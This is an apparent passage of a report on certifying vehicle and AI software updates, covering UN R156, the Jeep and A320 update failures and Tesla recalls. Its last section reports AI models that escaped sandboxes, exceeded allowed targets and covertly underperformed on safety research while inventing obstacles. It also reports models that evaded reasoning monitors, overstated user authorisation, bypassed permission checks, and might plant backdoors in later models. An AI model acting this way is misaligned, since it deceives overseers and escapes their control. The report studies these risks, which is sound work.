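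The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation 156 in November 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, 42 of the 43 parties present voted for it and none voted against. In the original text, RXSWINs are optional for a vehicle type. Under an interpretation of the 01 series discussed in 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a maker that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN to every system approval it assesses during the update process, unless it plans no software updates for that system. Under a proposal in the same document, makers would no longer have to declare every change of software version separately.

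For this to work, the regulations for steering, braking and other systems also have to mention the identifiers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) summarises a plan to amend 13 regulations. One of them, on automatic emergency braking, would cover a production version of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake. Because cars have long lives, the plan would also let a maker obtain separate approvals for the software of registered cars and of new ones, for instance when the hardware changes on the production line, without repeating tests unnecessarily. The maker could also keep extending an approval for updates after it stops building the model.

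The working party responsible for automated and connected vehicles discussed this plan in September 2026 and asked for the revised text to be issued formally at its next session. In February 2026 the representative of OICA, the car makers' association, questioned the value of adding identifiers to each regulation and warned of circular references to UN Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September OICA added that more than 100 regulations would need amending, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). OICA's doubts about the value are unsurprising, since car makers would have to do much of the paperwork, but the number of regulations is a real obstacle.

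A second dispute is about who should audit the maker. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle type, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. In March 2026 it proposed that the same authority should do both. Britain replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, and that ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, has no such obligation. By May, Germany, Britain, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had submitted a joint proposal on the authorities' role, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. The expert group was still reviewing proposals on the subject in September.

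Authorities also seem to trust each other's audits less than each other's tests. Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept type approvals granted by the others. But when experts asked in September 2025 whether countries should also accept each other's certificates for management systems, several delegations opposed automatic recognition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Their caution is understandable, because two auditors may well disagree on whether a testing process is appropriate, while two laboratories that measure the same braking distance should get similar results.

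ISO 24089, "Road vehicles – Software update engineering", was published in 2023 and could reduce these differences. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest standard to UN Regulation 156. A 2025 proposal would map the regulation's requirements to the standard. A 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to the standard in non-mandatory guidance on how makers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. A maker can use ISO 24089 to organise its evidence, but the authority still has to decide whether that evidence satisfies the regulation.

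### Red Hat's attempt at continuous certification

UN Regulation 156 reduces the number of versions that an outsider has to approve, while the software company Red Hat set out to speed up the approval itself. In 2021 it announced that it would develop a version of the Linux operating system for cars that would keep its safety certification while receiving updates throughout its life. The certification company exida would certify the system continuously, using a scheme based on what exida's Jonathan Moore called a "continuously enhanced safety case".

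A certificate applies to one configuration of the software on particular hardware. According to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, certifying something as complex as a car's operating system can take three to five years, and recertifying it after a small change can take most of another year. Red Hat therefore wanted certification to become part of the update process and to keep pace with ordinary security fixes and new features. It acknowledged that this would take a lot of engineering and might require changes to the ISO 26262 certification process. Red Hat sells the proposed solution, so it may make the old process sound worse than it is, and it doesn't give the cases behind its figures.

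The first certificates covered parts of the system:

- In June 2024 exida certified the Linux mathematics library to ASIL B, the second-lowest level in ISO 26262, as Henry-Stocker (2024), in *Linux in your car*, reported.
- In January 2025 it certified the subsystems that let safety-critical and ordinary programs share a chip and an operating system. According to exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025), Red Hat had provided evidence of "freedom from interference", meaning that a crash in the music player, for example, cannot disable a safety function.

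In May 2025, exida certified the whole operating system to ASIL B. Red Hat planned a full release for the third quarter of that year, first on a Renesas chip and then on a Qualcomm chip. It also said it had met its 2021 goal of a continuously certified Linux platform.

This last claim goes beyond the evidence. Moore's own statement in the same announcement concerned "this first release". One certificate shows that an assessor will accept an operating system built from open-source components, which many people in the field had doubted. To show that certification is continuous, Red Hat would need a series of later certificates, each issued soon after the update it covers. The first certificate took about four years from the 2021 announcement, which is within the three to five years that Red Hat gives for the traditional process. But Red Hat and exida were also developing a new method during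 those years, and certification was supposed to be faster for later releases.

It is unclear whether exida has recertified later releases at the pace of updates. Red Hat's 2021 and 2025 announcements don't give recertification times or specify which patches exida would examine and which Red Hat could release by itself. Red Hat's October 2026 news is about a collaboration with Ferrous Systems on safety-qualified tools for the Rust programming language, not recertification (Red Hat (2026)). As Sherwood (2025) pointed out in *It's raining Linux certifications :)*, exida keeps a public register that includes the certificate and the safety assessment, so the question should be fairly easy to settle. Comparing the certificate dates with Red Hat's release dates would show how long each update waited for certification.

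A car maker would still have safety work to do even if exida certified every patch within a day. The operating system is a "safety element out of context", so Red Hat, like Volvo's suppliers in the previous section, states its assumptions, and each car maker has to show that its car meets them. An update that changes one of these assumptions may therefore require every car maker that uses the system to revise its own safety case.

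### Changes authorised in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices can use a predetermined change control plan. The maker specifies certain future changes, and the regulator authorises them before they happen.

If SMIRK came under such a scheme, its developers might ask permission to vary the braking threshold between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds, provided each new setting passed an agreed set of simulator tests. They could then move from 4 seconds to 4.3 without returning to the regulator. The change to 5 seconds considered earlier would fall outside the plan.

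A predetermined plan differs from UN Regulation 156 mainly in when the regulator considers a change. With a plan, the regulator judges the type of change beforehand. Under the UN regulation, it approves the maker's method of classifying changes, and the maker then classifies each one as it arises. A plan gives the regulator a clearer idea of what it has agreed to. It suits changes that the maker can foresee, such as adjusting a threshold or retraining a model on more data of the same kind. It is less useful for urgent security patches, because the maker can't describe in advance how to fix a vulnerability that hasn't been found.

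### A good process can release a bad version

The main objection to approving the process is that it can still produce a version of the software that hurts people. Auditors can establish that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but its engineers can make a mistake that the procedures don't catch. The sprint audits at QUMAS, the document software firm, had the same limitation.

UN Regulation 156 is weakest where the maker decides that an update doesn't need approval. In the earlier example of two redundant brake channels, engineers who left a shared gateway out of their model would have concluded that the update changed nothing. They could have answered every question in the regulation honestly and released the update without asking the authority.

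Supporters of process approval can reply that approving every version doesn't prevent such mistakes either, because an assessor who receives the same incomplete model may also miss the gateway. They can also point out that, after release, the authority may check at any time whether the maker still complies and may withdraw its certificate. A maker without a certificate cannot get new vehicle types approved, a serious penalty for a company that depends on launching new models. The maker must also keep records of which cars each update was meant for and make those records available for market surveillance and recalls. If a version turns out to be dangerous, the authority can find out which cars were due to receive it, and the maker can send a correction over the same wireless connection.

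This reply is strongest for faults that show up quickly. Suppose an update introduces a rare steering fault that causes one accident per 10 million car-days. A fleet of 500,000 cars would have one such accident every 20 days on average, and investigators would still have to connect the accidents with the update. Releasing the update to 5,000 cars first would limit the harm but would be a poor way to discover the fault, since those cars would average one such accident every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

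Monitoring would work much better if the cars reported a warning sign that is more common than accidents. If drivers had to correct the steering 10,000 times for every accident, the first 5,000 cars would produce about five corrections a day, and the maker could stop the release within a week or so. The maker would need to know which sign to look for and have comparable figures from before the update.

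The technical requirements of UN Regulation 156 do not oblige makers to release updates in stages or to monitor how updated cars behave on the road. The maker must be able to tell the owner whether the installation succeeded, but that does not show how the car behaves afterwards. The maker's records support a recall, but the power to order one comes from other laws, and an authority can use it only after someone has recognised the danger. Process approval therefore depends heavily on how quickly makers and authorities notice a bad update, and on how many cars have installed it by then.

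## What software updates did in vehicles and aircraft

In October 2025, owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, noticed a faulty software update within days. By then the update was on as many as 24,238 cars in the United States. Later that month, an Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise, and investigators came to suspect its flight-control software, which had gone through aviation's much slower approval process.

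### A Jeep update that cut drive power

Some owners installed the Jeep Wrangler 4xe update on Friday 10 October, according to WardsAuto. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) describes it as a routine patch for the telematics system, which connects the car to outside networks. Cars then began to lose power. One owner told Hurd's publication that she could not leave her neighbourhood without her car losing power.

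The manufacturer, FCA US, explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. After the update, incomplete communication between the telematics unit and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset. If this happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning.

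FCA US opened an investigation on Tuesday 14 October, after a holiday weekend. The same day, NHTSA phoned the company about more than 200 complaints and considerable discussion in online forums, and the Canadian regulator reported seven more complaints by email. FCA US held 235 records that might relate to the fault: 111 from customer assistance, 69 field reports and 55 other service records. It had received them between 10 and 14 October, so it may have been receiving warnings for four days before the formal investigation began. The company decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect and filed the recall on the 17th. It knew of no accidents or injuries. A Canadian notice, *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025), covered another 1,707 vehicles.

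The recall came very quickly, one week after the update. It helped that the fault was common, appeared almost immediately, and was impossible for drivers to miss.

Sources describe the temporary fix in three ways, though they may all mean the same action. FCA US told NHTSA that it had prevented further power loss with "an update to the backend policy", presumably a setting on its servers. The Canadian notice mentions an over-the-air software update, and Hurd reports that rolling back the original update solved the problem. The fix came too late for owners who had already had their cars towed to a dealer. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall* letter asked owners to wait for a second letter and then book a dealer appointment for the permanent repair.

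### What the Jeep case shows about impact analysis and staged release

FCA US changed software in the telematics unit, which does not drive the wheels. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), nevertheless lists the fault under the propulsion system. An engineer who considered only the purpose of the changed component would have classed the update as harmless. UN Regulation 156, where it applies, requires manufacturers to look for such dependencies between components. In this case, it would have been useful to ask how the hybrid control processor behaves when a message from the telematics unit arrives late, incomplete or not at all.

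It is unclear whether FCA US's engineers asked that question. The company left the cause field blank on the recall form and did not describe its testing. The engineers may have missed the connection, or they may have known about it but tested it on cars with a different combination of hardware and software, or run tests too short for the fault to appear. Better traceability would help in the first case, a wider range of test cars in the second, and longer tests in the third. Without knowing which of these happened, we cannot blame the fault on automated testing or on haste.

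The form also does not record whether FCA US staged the release. In a staged release, the maker updates a small share of the fleet first, monitors those cars, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. A rough calculation suggests that this would have worked well here. Suppose all 25,945 recalled cars in the two countries received the update on 10 October and each was driven for one hour a day. By the end of 14 October they would have been driven for about 130,000 hours, and 235 records in that time is about one per 550 hours. At that rate, a first stage of 1,000 cars would have had about a 97% chance of producing at least one report within two days.

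Some of the 235 records may concern the same car, which would make the fault rarer than this, but many owners probably did not contact the company, which would make it more common. Recognizing the fault is harder than estimating how common it is, because one complaint about a stalled hybrid does not look like an emergency. Automatic reports of processor resets would help, as reports of steering corrections would in the previous section's example.

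### An A320 update that passed certification

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to the investigation record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American accident investigations, the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2026) quotes an early statement from the investigators that the descent lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

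The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps to control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1. Aviation has long had remedies for this problem. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the main one is redundancy, in which three channels do the same calculation and the two correct channels outvote the corrupted one. Software can add a second layer of protection. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another.

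Daniels, who helped write the aviation software standard DO-178C, suspects that the new version, L104, made the computer more vulnerable to radiation by adding a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose data the software did too little to protect. He calls this a guess, since Airbus had released no further details. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, considered two other possibilities. The hardware might differ between versions, or L104 might act on a condition that its predecessor never checked, and a corrupted value could trigger that action.

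EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, states that a software update introduced the susceptibility, and that the problem "manifested itself" on the JetBlue flight. But the American investigators list the design of the ELAC software only as a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and their investigation was still open at the time.

Regulators acted before they were certain because Airbus had warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, the day of the Airbus announcement, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where this could be done. Operators of about 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend doing this work, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate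 Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

Most aircraft were fixed by rolling back to the previous software version, L103+. AirInsight describes this as a fairly simple two-hour job, but it did not suit every aircraft. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, distinguish about 1,000 older jets from the majority that could take a quick update in the cockpit. Ladkin pointed out that EASA's wording, "replace or modify", allowed for exchanging the computer itself.

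Airlines can load only flight-control software that the authorities have approved, so slow certification let this fault through. This kind of fault was already known, as EASA and its American counterpart had both published guidance on radiation upsets years earlier. In a later message, Ladkin wrote that people were astonished that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Standard tests can easily miss such a fault because the software behaves as required until a particle strikes at the wrong moment. Engineers can deliberately flip bits during a test, but the new function must be running when they do.

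### What rollback can and cannot do

Rollback was quick in both cases because the companies had an earlier version with a good record in service and could return to it without fully understanding the fault. Six months later, long after the fleet had been modified, Daniels could still only guess at the cause of the A320 upset.

Rolling back an update also removes whatever it was meant to add or fix. This hardly mattered for the Jeep because, according to Hurd, the patch wasn't fixing anything critical. It may have mattered more for the A320. A FlightGlobal headline described the L104 update as designed to protect against loss of control in flight, though Ladkin, who referred readers to the article, warned that parts of it might mislead. If the headline is right, the airlines gave up that protection to regain resistance to radiation. Daniels assumes that Airbus will bring the new function back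 in a form that resists radiation, and in 2026 EASA replaced its emergency order with one that offers airlines other ways to comply. Rolling back a security patch would be a harder choice, because it would reopen a hole that attackers may by then know about.

Rollback also has no effect until someone decides to use it. EASA issued its order 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and airlines could keep flying with L104 in the meantime. Staged release complements rollback because a maker that has updated only part of its fleet has fewer vehicles at risk while it decides whether to roll back.

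### Recall repairs over the air

The wireless connection that spread the Jeep fault can also deliver repairs, and American recall records show how much faster owners receive them this way. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and sent the remedy over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 89.7% of the cars had it by the end of March 2024, 94.4% by the end of June and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

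For comparison, FCA US recalled 91,787 vehicles for another loss of drive power and, according to its instructions, had dealers reprogram the hybrid control processors. Owners began to receive letters on 14 October 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V576* (2026) gives a completion rate of 57% by the end of 2025 and 74% by the end of March 2026. This recall and Tesla's both changed only software, so much of the difference in completion probably comes from the need to visit a dealer. But the companies and their customers also differ, and Tesla can start sending a remedy before the letters go out.

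Comparing Tesla's recalls with each other removes some of these differences. In 2023 it recalled 15,869 cars whose seat belts might detach, and sent service staff to repair or replace the belts (The Washington Times (2024)). By the eighth quarterly report, 87.4% of those cars had been through the recall process, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025). The Autopilot recall had passed that percentage by its first report. In a recall of 25 vehicles, Tesla (2025) told the regulator that every car had installed the remedy before the deadline for notifying owners by letter, so it sent none.

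Even over-the-air updates are slow to reach the last few per cent of cars. Two years after the Autopilot recall, 23,728 cars still did not have the remedy, almost as many as the whole American Jeep recall covered.

### Doubts about the Autopilot remedy

A completion rate measures how many cars installed the new software, not whether it made them safer. NHTSA had doubts about the Autopilot update within months.

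The original problem was drivers who stopped paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. Tesla's remedy included stricter driver monitoring, larger warnings on some models, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

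On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this was enough, as recorded in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It set out its concerns to Tesla two weeks later in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Cars with the remedy installed had been in 20 crashes of the kinds that had prompted the recall.
- In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator's engineers could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
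- One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on that was meant to reduce confusion, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving.
- Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same crashes, but had left them out of the recall.

The 20 crashes are limited evidence against the remedy, because even one that halved the number of crashes would leave many in a fleet of two million cars. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needed the distances driven on Autopilot with and without the new software, and it asked Tesla for weekly figures. The test result is stronger evidence because it compares the old and new versions directly, although only with the camera covered. The opt-in setting is a weakness in any case, because the drivers who most need a safeguard may be the least likely to look for it in a menu.

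Other over-the-air repairs have satisfied regulators. In June 2026, NHTSA closed its analysis of failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas after a recall and an over-the-air fix, according to Quartz (2026). Such investigations can take a long time, though. The agency opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected braking, which SMIRK's developers called ghost braking, and closed it in 2026 after finding little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A company that releases software every two weeks would have issued roughly a hundred versions during that inquiry.

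### How much driving it takes to trust a version

Suppose a maker wants to show from road data alone that a dangerous failure happens less than once in ten million hours. In IEC 61508, this is the limit for a continuously operating function at SIL 3, the second-strictest level. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a limit λ, it must run without failure for a time T long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. This requires λT to be at least ln 20, or about 3. If λ is one failure per ten million hours, T is about 30 million hours.

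A fleet the size of the American Jeep recall, with each car driven one hour a day, would need

30,000,000 ÷ 24,238 ≈ 1,240 days,

or about three years and five months. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the maker instead replaced the software every two weeks, each version would collect about 339,000 hours. Without any failures, this supports a claim of less than one failure in about 113,000 hours, which is nearly 90 times weaker than the target.

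Larger fleets accumulate operating hours much faster. Tesla's two million cars would reach 30 million hours in about 15 days, but only if the function ran whenever the cars were driven, which Autopilot does not.

The calculation also assumes that the maker hears about every failure. NHTSA found that Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash, because a car needs a mobile connection and an intact antenna to report one. Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. A maker that heard of only 18% of failures would need about 167 million hours without a reported failure to support the same claim, which the Jeep fleet would take almost 19 years to accumulate.

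### When data from the previous version still counts

A company that releases updates frequently cannot gather all its safety evidence again for each one, so it has to reuse evidence from earlier versions. This is reasonable if the update cannot affect the failure that the evidence concerns, either directly or through something the components share, and if people use the vehicle in much the same way as before. If a new feature encourages drivers to use a brake assistant on motorways, the assistant's record on country roads becomes less relevant, even if its code is unchanged.

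The Jeep shows how easily the first condition can fail. FCA US named only the telematics software as the faulty component. An engineer looking only at the hybrid control processor might have counted every hour of driving before 10 October as evidence of its reliability, but those hours would not have predicted how it behaved the next day.

A small doubt about the impact analysis can therefore outweigh a very long record. Suppose engineers have 30 million good hours from the old version and are 99% sure that the update does not affect the brakes. If they are wrong, the brakes will fail once in 10,000 hours. The 1% doubt alone contributes

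0.01 × 1/10,000 = one failure per million hours

to the rate they should expect, which is ten times the target. More driving with the old version would not reduce it.

Driving with the new version does, and surprisingly fast. Let p be the engineers' probability that the update introduced a dangerous fault. After T hours without a failure, the fault's contribution to the expected rate is at most about

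p ÷ (2.718 × T),

however often the fault would strike. The reason is that a frequent fault would very probably have appeared by then, while a rare one adds little to the rate. With p at 1%, the contribution falls below one in ten million after about 37,000 hours. A first stage of 1,000 cars would need 37 days for this, and the whole Jeep fleet about a day and a half. With p at 10%, both would take ten times as long.

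This result averages over what the engineers believe, so it is a weaker claim than 95% confidence from road data alone, and it depends on an honest estimate of p. But it gives a sensible way to combine three sources of evidence, none of which would be much use by itself. The old version's record covers what has not changed, impact analysis keeps p small, and a staged release catches the frequent faults that the analysis missed.

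The method is weakest against faults like the A320's, which depended on radiation striking at a bad moment and might well not have appeared in a few weeks on a few aircraft. Even a small remaining rate may be too high for a failure that could destroy an aircraft, so engineers would still have to find such a fault by analysis or by provoking it in tests.

### Comparing fast release with slow release

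The Jeep and A320 cases do not show whether releasing updates quickly is better or worse than releasing them slowly. The quick Jeep release and the slow A320 release are both known because they went wrong. To compare the two approaches, we would also need to know how many updates of each kind went well, and neither company's recall documents contain that number.

The comparison also depends on the measure. If one maker releases 26 updates a year and another releases one, and each has a single dangerous update in five years, the first is 26 times as reliable per update but only equally reliable per year. For people in the vehicles, the most relevant measure is harm per hour of use, which has to include harm from known faults while a repair waits for approval. A maker that releases repairs slowly could have very few bad updates and still do worse on that measure.

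The injury counts don't settle the comparison either. Twenty-two people were hurt on the A320 and FCA US knew of no injuries in the Jeeps, but the aircraft was carrying 124 people, and a car that loses power in fast traffic can easily kill someone. The cause of the Jeep fault is unpublished and that of the A320 fault is uncertain, so it isn't clear that the pace of release contributed to either. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by counting the recalls that updates caused at many manufacturers, and dividing by the number of updates and by the hours that vehicles spent running them. Regulators already collect the recalls, but manufacturers would have to supply the update counts and running hours.

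## Whether frontier AI development fits these methods

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Developers release such models infrequently by agile standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Version 5.1 followed around the start of September and version 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). These versions came ten to twelve weeks apart, whereas QUMAS, the document software firm, finished a sprint every three weeks. The size of each change is a bigger problem than the frequency, because new training can alter almost anything the model does.

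Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its answers improve. The system of filters, prompts, tools and access rules around the weights is closer to ordinary software. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model but differ in the system around it. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone may use it, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

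### Requirements and traceability

SMIRK's developers set targets for recognising pedestrians at given distances and built the braking system to meet them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why developers of frontier models can't work this way. These developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out what it can do by testing it afterwards.

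Developers can still set the limits before they test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical reading of Anthropic's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company doesn't do this clearly enough. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have reached it. A company that chooses the number only after seeing the result doesn't have a requirement as safety standards use the word. Anthropic could correct this fairly easily by publishing the number beforehand.

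Traceability is harder to repair. A developer can record which data, code and settings produced each version, which tests it passed and who approved it, and an auditor at QUMAS would recognise such records. But they don't connect a behaviour to the training that caused it or to the weights that produce it. Nobody can identify the weights in SMIRK's network that recognise a child either, but its developers could link each requirement to a small set of images and tests. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments based on tracing behaviour to components cannot fully apply to large neural networks.

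### What a training change affects

Of these methods, impact analysis fits frontier AI development worst. If a developer raises SMIRK's braking threshold, an engineer can find the code and requirements that use it. But training a frontier model further on programming can also alter weights that it uses for medical questions, and nobody can reliably list in advance which behaviours will change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which further training quickly eroded a model's safeguards, even when the people doing it had no bad intentions.

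Retraining SMIRK's network could change all its weights too. But SMIRK performs only one task, and its developers could retest it with the same images and accuracy targets. It also rejects camera input that doesn't resemble its training data. A frontier model can't be restricted this narrowly, because people pay for its ability to handle requests that its developers didn't foresee. The difficulty therefore comes from the model's generality at least as much as from its use of a neural network.

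A model's behavior can change a lot between versions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 showed less tendency to escape from sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from everything outside them. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026).

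OpenAI found a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

Astra also got worse in a way that this test could not reveal. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra did poorer work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and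 was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, so it was mainly concerned that the model hid what it was doing.

OpenAI had trained both models and could compare them directly, but it did not find the exact cause of the drop. An impact analysis would have had to predict the drop.

### Tests and field data from earlier versions

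A delivery pipeline can run the same tests on every version of a model, and OpenAI could give Sol and Astra the same task. But the tests may not check for the right things, because developers often learn what to test from the last incident, as with OpenAI's test of unauthorised targets. Tests that cover Sol's known faults give little protection against a fault that Sol didn't have. OpenAI's staff noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, but the company's monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

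Small samples are another limit. A model that goes out of bounds in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 trials, so a result of 0% means little without the number of trials. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than in ordinary use. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, considered its own tests of Astra less informative for this reason.

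Data from real use can reveal much rarer problems. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic estimates that these cases, combined with very rare ones in which the model started other agents with permission checks switched off, make up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs once in 10,000 tests. A popular model can handle that many requests very quickly, whereas showing that the Jeep fleet's software met a strict safety target would have taken years.

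Developers can therefore build up a record of a new version's common faults within days. They can't safely rely on the old version's record, because new training may alter the relevant behaviour and people tend to give better models longer and riskier tasks. The previous section's formula for combining old and new evidence also needs an estimate of the chance that an update introduced a fault. Engineers might defend an estimate of 1% for a small change to a brake, but nobody has a good basis for such a figure when a model's weights have changed.

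The monitors also need rechecking. Some of them read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, but that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors in tests that mostly instructed them to try. If a new model is better at hiding faults, fewer recorded faults in the field may reflect worse monitoring rather than better behaviour.

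Many failures can also happen at once. The calculations for cars assumed that failures occur independently at a steady rate, but every copy of a model has the same weights. If one user publishes a way around the safeguards, thousands of others can use it the same day.

### Rollback

A company can withdraw a bad version of a hosted model more easily than a bad version of a car's software, because it controls the servers that run the model. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives Anthropic's documentation. The cause was an American export-control directive rather than a faulty update, but the case shows how quickly a model can be withdrawn. Fable 5 also had a limited built-in fallback, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead when safeguards detected certain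 sensitive topics.

A developer can't roll back weights that people have already downloaded. Companies that build on someone else's model may not be able to roll back either. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider can change a model without notice, so the owner of a system that depends on it can't freeze the version an assessor examined.

Unlike the software in cars, frontier models help to write code and conduct research, including work on later models. In its April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model might insert backdoors into code to help later models, or poison their training data. Restoring an earlier model would leave both kinds of damage in place. Developers would need trace links from each model to the code and data it produced, so that they could find and recheck that output. This is ordinary traceability, and tools like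 the ones at QUMAS could record much of it.

### Filters, prompts, tools and access rules

The methods work better for changes outside the model's weights. Suppose Anthropic loosens a filter so that Fable answers more chemistry homework. Engineers can identify the requests that will now reach the stronger model, repeat the attacks they previously tried on that filter, and keep the existing evidence about other filters. This is effectively incremental certification. Anthropic would have reason to make such changes often, because it tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, which meant they sometimes caught harmless requests, and it promised to reduce these false alarms.

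Anthropic also revises its safety documentation after release. In June 2026, it changed the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and risks, to clarify that certain concerns related to an earlier version of the safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It also corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A pipeline that generated the summary from the same record as the main text would have prevented this mismatch.

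Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what continuous assurance of safeguards could look like. Their hypothetical developer wants to keep the expected harm from novices who misuse an AI assistant below a limit. The procedure has several steps:

- Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
- A "red team" of paid attackers tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes.
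- Another group tests how easily an attacker can return after the developer closes an account, and the developer adds the lost time to the red team's results.
- A mathematical model converts the times into an estimate of harm, since many people would give up if an attack took long enough.

The red team continues its work after release. The developer adds newly discovered attacks to the training data and updates the assistant and filters every 24 hours.

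A safety case tied to one version would go out of date every day. Clymer and colleagues instead base theirs on how quickly the developer can react. The developer has to show that its tests put an upper bound on the risk over the next month, and that it can fix or restrict the assistant within that time. If the estimated risk is 60% of the limit and could rise by at most 30 percentage points in a month, the assistant may stay available. At 75%, the developer should already be acting, because the risk could pass the limit before a repair is ready. The one-month period is an example, and a real company would have to prove that it could meet its own deadline.

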